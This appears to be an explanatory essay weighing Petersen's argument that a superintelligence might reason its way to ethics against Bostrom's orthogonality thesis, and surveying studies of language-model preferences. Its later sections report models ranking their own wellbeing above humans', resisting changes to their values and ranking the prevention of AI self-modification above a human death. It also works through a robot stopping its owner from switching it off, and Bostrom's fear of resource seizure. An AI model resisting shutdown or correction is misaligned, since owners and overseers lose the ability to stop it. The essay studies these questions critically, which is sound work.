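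In the experiments with agents, researchers took a complete task and hid part of it, so every question had a correct answer. But if Alice asks for "a good report" on her thesis, she may not yet know what she wants. She may find out only when she sees a draft, and by then a slow agent could have spent hours on the wrong one. The agent could instead show her two rough outlines in the first few minutes, so she could specify the goal before it commits to either.

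## Would reasoning turn a machine's own goals into common ones?

An assistant that shows Alice two outlines lets her make a vague goal more definite. Petersen argued in 2016 that a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than people, might make its own vague goals more definite and come to take everyone's goals into account. If so, a machine could start with its own goal and reason its way to a common one.

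Petersen was replying to Nick Bostrom, who fears that a superintelligence built to make as many paperclips as possible would turn everything into paperclips, including people.

### From paperclips to ethics

The argument runs as follows:

1. Programmers can't write out a complex final goal in advance, so the machine has to learn what its goal requires.
2. It learns this by looking for coherence among its beliefs and goals, which is Petersen's answer to Hume's dilemma.
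3. A coherent plan relies on the agent's future selves to carry it out, so the machine's goals have to fit together over time.
4. Software can copy itself, split and exchange memories. There may be no fact about whether a later program is the same machine or a descendant, so the machine will treat its descendants' goals like those of its future selves.
5. The link also runs backwards. Just as the machine directs its successors towards its goals, its designers directed it towards theirs, so what they wanted is highly relevant to what its goal is.
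6. No sharp line separates the designers' goals from other people's. The machine will therefore look for coherence among everyone's goals, and Petersen thinks that this plausibly is ethical reasoning.

The link to the designers would already lead the machine to make only useful paperclips, since it could work out why people want them. But a designer may be malicious. Petersen imagines a mad scientist who wants to turn everyone into paperclips to take revenge on her first boss, at an office supply store. To protect people from her, the machine has to consider everyone else's goals too. The result would be close to Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, but the machine would reach it without being instructed to.

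### Future Tuesdays

Petersen supports the claim about future selves with an example from Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pain as most people do, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would rather have an agonising operation next Tuesday than a mildly painful one next Wednesday. He has no false beliefs, and when Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. Parfit took this to show that some final goals are irrational. If he was right, making paperclips even when this harms everyone else might be irrational too, and a superintelligence might see this.

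In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) answers that Parfit's man could still be excellent at predicting, planning and choosing means to an end, which is roughly how Bostrom defines intelligence. A machine could be just as intelligent and have goals just as strange.

Petersen replies with a version of the case by the philosopher Sharon Street. Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows that on the day she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to plan how to stop herself. She might hire thugs to drag her to the hospital, but on Tuesday she will know every detail of the plan. Hortense is bad at planning, as well as odd, by a standard Bostrom himself accepts. He holds that intelligent agents generally have reason to keep their final goals from changing, because they are more likely to achieve a goal if they still have it later.

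Hortense's score for the same world, u(w, i, t), is good on Monday and terrible on Tuesday. She could plan much better if her scores did not depend on t. But a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible every day has no such conflict with its later selves. Street also describes a person who still feels pain on Tuesdays but doesn't mind it, and Petersen agrees that this person could coherently be indifferent to future Tuesdays. Hortense's example therefore counts against plans that a later self will undo, but not against strange goals in general.

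### From future selves to other people

To extend the argument from future selves to other people, Petersen also has to remove the goal's dependence on i, the person who holds it. Thomas Nagel and Parfit had attempted something similar for human beings. If Alice should give up a pleasure today for a greater one next year, perhaps she should also give it up for a greater pleasure of Ben's. The usual objection is that Alice will enjoy her own pleasure next year but not Ben's. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that, according to common sense, the distinction between individuals is "real and fundamental". He did not see how anyone could prove that this distinction is irrelevant to what a person should ultimately aim at.

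Parfit tried to show that the distinction is less deep than it seems. This is hard to show with humans because they have separate bodies, but Petersen thinks software makes it easier to see. If a program can be a person of moral value, duplicating it shows that there is in general no sharp line between such persons.

However, two copies can want different things even if nobody can say which of them is the original. Armstrong examines this with a standard probability puzzle in which experimenters wake Sleeping Beauty on Monday and, depending on a coin toss, may wake her again on Tuesday with no memory of Monday. In another version, they create one or two copies of her in identical rooms. Armstrong remarks that the Monday copy might be unwilling to give up a chocolate so that the Tuesday copy could have three. If both awakenings happen and each chocolate adds 1 to the wellbeing of whoever eats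 it, the Monday copy's choice depends on what she cares about.

| What each copy cares about | Keep one chocolate | Give it up | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single cause, such as more paperclips | 0 | 0 | Either |
| The total wellbeing of everyone | 1 | 3 | Give it up |
| The average wellbeing | 0.5 | 1.5 | Give it up |
| Only her own wellbeing, not her other copy's | 1 | 0 | Keep it |

Copies in the first three rows have a common goal. Selfish copies are rivals, even though they reason identically and would each state their goal as "everything to me". Copying an agent therefore produces a common goal only if the original goal did not depend on who held it.

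A selfish agent could try to settle the matter before it is copied. On Sunday, Beauty might regard both later selves as herself and decide that the Monday self should give up the chocolate. Armstrong assumes that agents can commit themselves to future decisions unless the later copy has forgotten the commitment or has different preferences. Selfish copies do have different preferences, so something else would have to hold them to the agreement. Even a binding agreement would cover only the copies, and the assistant has no similar reason to include Alice, who was never going to be one of its copies.

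The link back to the designers has a different weakness, because a machine can know what it was made for without wanting it. A farmer may have a child to pass on the farm, and the child can understand this perfectly and still become a pianist. Petersen could reply that the child already has definite goals, whereas the machine is still working out what its goal means, and its designers' intentions are the best evidence. This is a good reply if the machine takes its goal to be whatever the designers meant. But a machine could instead settle on the meaning of "paperclip" that best fits its other beliefs, and ignore why anybody wanted paperclips. Coherence alone gives the machine no reason to prefer the designers' meaning, so somebody would have to build in that deference.

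### Coherent but cruel

Some philosophers, including Christine Korsgaard, have argued that being a coherent agent is enough to commit someone to morality. Allan Gibbard objected that there could be a thoroughly coherent Caligula, a tyrant who seeks to maximise suffering. Petersen takes the objection seriously, so he relies on the machine's beliefs about personal identity as well as on coherence.

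These beliefs might reform a Caligula who protected himself and tormented others, since he would have trouble justifying the different treatment. But Gibbard's Caligula wants suffering wherever it occurs. His score for a world doesn't depend on i, so learning that no sharp line separates him from his victims gives him no reason to stop. At most, it removes a reason to spare himself. The same is true of a machine that wants paperclips whoever makes or owns them. Petersen's argument can apply to these agents only if their goals are vague enough that other people's goals help determine what their own goals mean.

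Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is that an agent at any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. He allows a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis could be true even if there are moral facts and fully understanding them would motivate an agent, because a machine could be superb at planning and still lack whatever ability this understanding requires.

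The thesis is only about what is possible, so Petersen could accept it and still think that most superintelligences would be ethical. The disagreement is about whether intelligence is used only to find means to a goal. Petersen believes a machine must also use its intelligence to work out its final goal, in which case becoming more intelligent could change what it aims at.

A machine might not need to work out what a very simple goal is. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build an AI that counts grains of sand or calculates the digits of pi than one with human-like values. Petersen acknowledges that a designer might define a paperclip precisely by its alloy, shape and size, and tell the machine to make as many as possible. He is inclined to doubt that a superintelligence could have such a simple goal, because the many means available to it might make the goal itself more complex. But he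 writes that if it could, "we would still be in serious trouble".

Petersen estimates a roughly 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical. He did not calculate this figure, but he points out that all the steps together are much less likely to be true than any one of them. If the six steps above were independent and each had an 82% chance of being true, the chance of all six would be about 30%. Even 30% looks too high, because an agent could accept that persons have no sharp boundaries and still not care about anyone else, as the examples of selfish copies and Gibbard's Caligula show.

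### Asking models what they prefer

Nobody has a superintelligence to test, but researchers have looked for signs that existing language models put themselves first. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They asked which outcome each model would prefer, in both orders and usually ten times. They then looked for a mean score μ and a spread σ for each outcome that would best explain the answers, using the formula

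P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability. For example, if the means are 1 and 0 and both spreads are 0.5, the model should choose x about 92% of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. In the largest, the chance that preferences among three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle, as in the earlier holiday example, was below 1%. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models develop coherent values as they grow.

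To compare different people's lives, they varied the number N of lives and fitted a curve to the scores:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Suppose a is 1 for both Americans and Japanese, and b is 0 for Americans and 2.3 for Japanese. One Japanese life then scores 2.3, and so do ten American lives, because ln 10 is about 2.3. GPT-4o's answers implied roughly this exchange rate, and a similar rate of ten Christian lives to one atheist life. The model may deny valuing one nationality above another if asked directly.

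GPT-4o's answers also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans. Mazeika and colleagues call this a degree of selfishness. They also write of AI systems that value their own existence above human wellbeing, but this comparison used years of wellbeing, not survival. Showing that the preference was self-regarding would also require asking other models the same question. If a rival company's model also ranked GPT-4o's wellbeing above an American's, the ranking would look more like a shared opinion about GPT-4o than selfishness.

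In another test, Mazeika and colleagues asked models about futures in which their preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models were more averse to reversals of their strongest preferences. This fits Bostrom's view that intelligent agents have reason to protect their goals, though Mazeika and colleagues say it doesn't show that current models actively resist changes to their values. Reassuringly, larger models were also more opposed to gaining power by force.

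As models grew larger, their rankings became more alike. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models learned similar values from overlapping training data, so the similarity may not show that intelligence leads to common goals. Some of the agreement may also be only in wording. Two models that both rank "You receive $500,000" highly would compete for the money, because "you" refers to a different model each time.

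Training can move a model's preferences towards those of a group. Mazeika and colleagues had a language model simulate a citizens' assembly, using profiles based on American census data, and trained a small Llama model on the assembly's votes. The small model's agreement with the majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The citizens were simulated, and the model didn't reason its way to these preferences, but training is a more direct way to give a machine shared preferences than waiting for it to discover them.

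### Do the preferences last outside the test?

Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's scores changed little when they translated or rephrased the questions, added typos, or put long passages of code before the questions. But different kinds of answer from the same model may express different values. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the values in short answers and those in longer ones.

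*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) had five models choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. Some of the 50 outcomes were about the model itself, such as preventing its shutdown or a change to its values.

The broad ranking stayed much the same, with an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks, but the exchange rates changed. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate across the five conditions was 2.47 times the smallest. A shift of that size would turn a rate of ten lives to one into about four to one. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other three conditions.

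Outcomes about the model itself changed rank significantly in 22% of comparisons, the same as the average for all outcomes, and three of the five models kept them in exactly the same order throughout. Trhlik and colleagues nevertheless consider self-preservation one of the less stable areas. The results are better evidence against precise exchange rates than against models having any self-regarding preferences.

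Another test of coherence is to improve the option a model prefers. If it chooses A over B, it should also choose a better version of A over B. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most attractive, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

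| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning made these models considerably more coherent, but the largest model did worse than the medium-sized one. The test is strict, since one small dip among the seven versions is enough to fail. It also doesn't appear to have included outcomes about self-preservation. The improvement partly supports Petersen's expectation that reasoning increases coherence, but a selfish ranking could pass this test as easily as an impartial one.

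Even a coherent ranking may have little influence on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) measured the preferences of seven models, then gave them writing and translation tasks presented as competitions. They told each model that if its work won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who didn't know which was which preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance.

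The models were able to do better work, since their responses when directly asked to try hard beat their responses to the ordinary prompt in 76.8% of comparisons. They also did worse work for harmful causes. But the experiment promised policies and lives saved, not benefits to the model, so it doesn't show whether a model would work harder for its own survival.

In *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), twenty models chose between two tasks and then had to start on the one they picked. They were more likely to choose a short version of a task when it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. They avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Their favourite questions were usually ones the researchers had designed to elicit the sort of text models write when free to write anything. Wang and colleagues call this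 "leisure"-seeking, though models may simply favour answers they are already likely to produce. More capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences.

An outcome that a model ranks highly is a goal only if the model acts to bring it about. By that standard, Mazeika and colleagues found preferences, but not goals, about models' own wellbeing. Wang and colleagues came closer to finding goals, but the models were choosing work, not trying to keep themselves running.

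### Should a machine have self-regarding goals?

Suppose a designer could decide whether a household robot has a final goal for its own benefit, such as "that I keep running". The main argument against it is that the robot might then resist its owner. In the earlier example, a robot was 82% sure that Alice wanted coffee, and she could halt it before it poured the wrong drink. Letting her do so was worth 0.82, while preventing her was worth 0.64. Now add a reward s whenever the robot stays on:

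- letting Alice halt it: 0.82 + 0.82s
- preventing her: 0.64 + s.

The robot does better by preventing her if s is greater than 1. A small desire to keep running would do no harm here, but a designer would have to keep it small compared with everything Alice might want to stop. Leaving the desire out is simpler and also avoids the conflict between selfish copies, which could matter a great deal if a company runs a million copies of one assistant.

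A robot without this goal still has to look after itself. To make coffee, it should keep its battery charged, avoid the stairs and keep a backup of Alice's instructions. Bostrom points out that an agent with almost any goal that extends into the future has some reason to stay in existence, because it can then help achieve the goal. For software, he adds, it may matter more that some program continues to pursue the goal than that a particular copy survives.

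The designer therefore doesn't need to make survival a final goal, but leaving it out doesn't make the robot safe. If its only goal were "that Alice have coffee every morning", it would have a reason to stop her from switching it off even if she had given up coffee. If its goal is instead to serve her preferences, and it remains uncertain what they are, her reaching for the switch is evidence that it should stop. Maintaining itself is then useful only as long as she wants its help.

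Bostrom extends his reasoning to resources and threats, warning that a superintelligence might acquire unlimited resources and eliminate anyone who could interfere. Sharadin disputes this in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. He accepts that agents have reason to do what promotes their goals, but argues that the conclusion depends on what "promote" means. He examines two accounts, one based on probability and the other on how well an action fits a goal, and concludes that neither supports the claim that almost any goal would give a superintelligence reason to seize extreme amounts of resources. If he is right, designers have less to fear from self-maintenance in general, but would still have to check what each machine's goal gives it reason to do.

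One argument for giving machines interests of their own is that people could then offer an AI something it wants in return for its cooperation, as an employer does. Wang and colleagues mention such trade as one reason to study AI preferences, but Zhou and Ackerman's results give little sign that it would work with present models. If a machine's interests also mattered morally, switching it off might wrong it, so a designer who added a desire to survive would create an avoidable conflict between the machine and its owner.

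None of this rules out goals that refer to the machine without being selfish. An assistant with the neutral goal "that there be fewer lies" might lie to Omar to prevent two other people from lying. One with the indexical goal "that I not lie" would not. Bostrom similarly suggests that an agent might adopt keeping its own commitments as a final goal, so that others could trust it. A promise is useful to Omar only if the assistant that made it, or a copy that takes over its work, treats the promise as its own.
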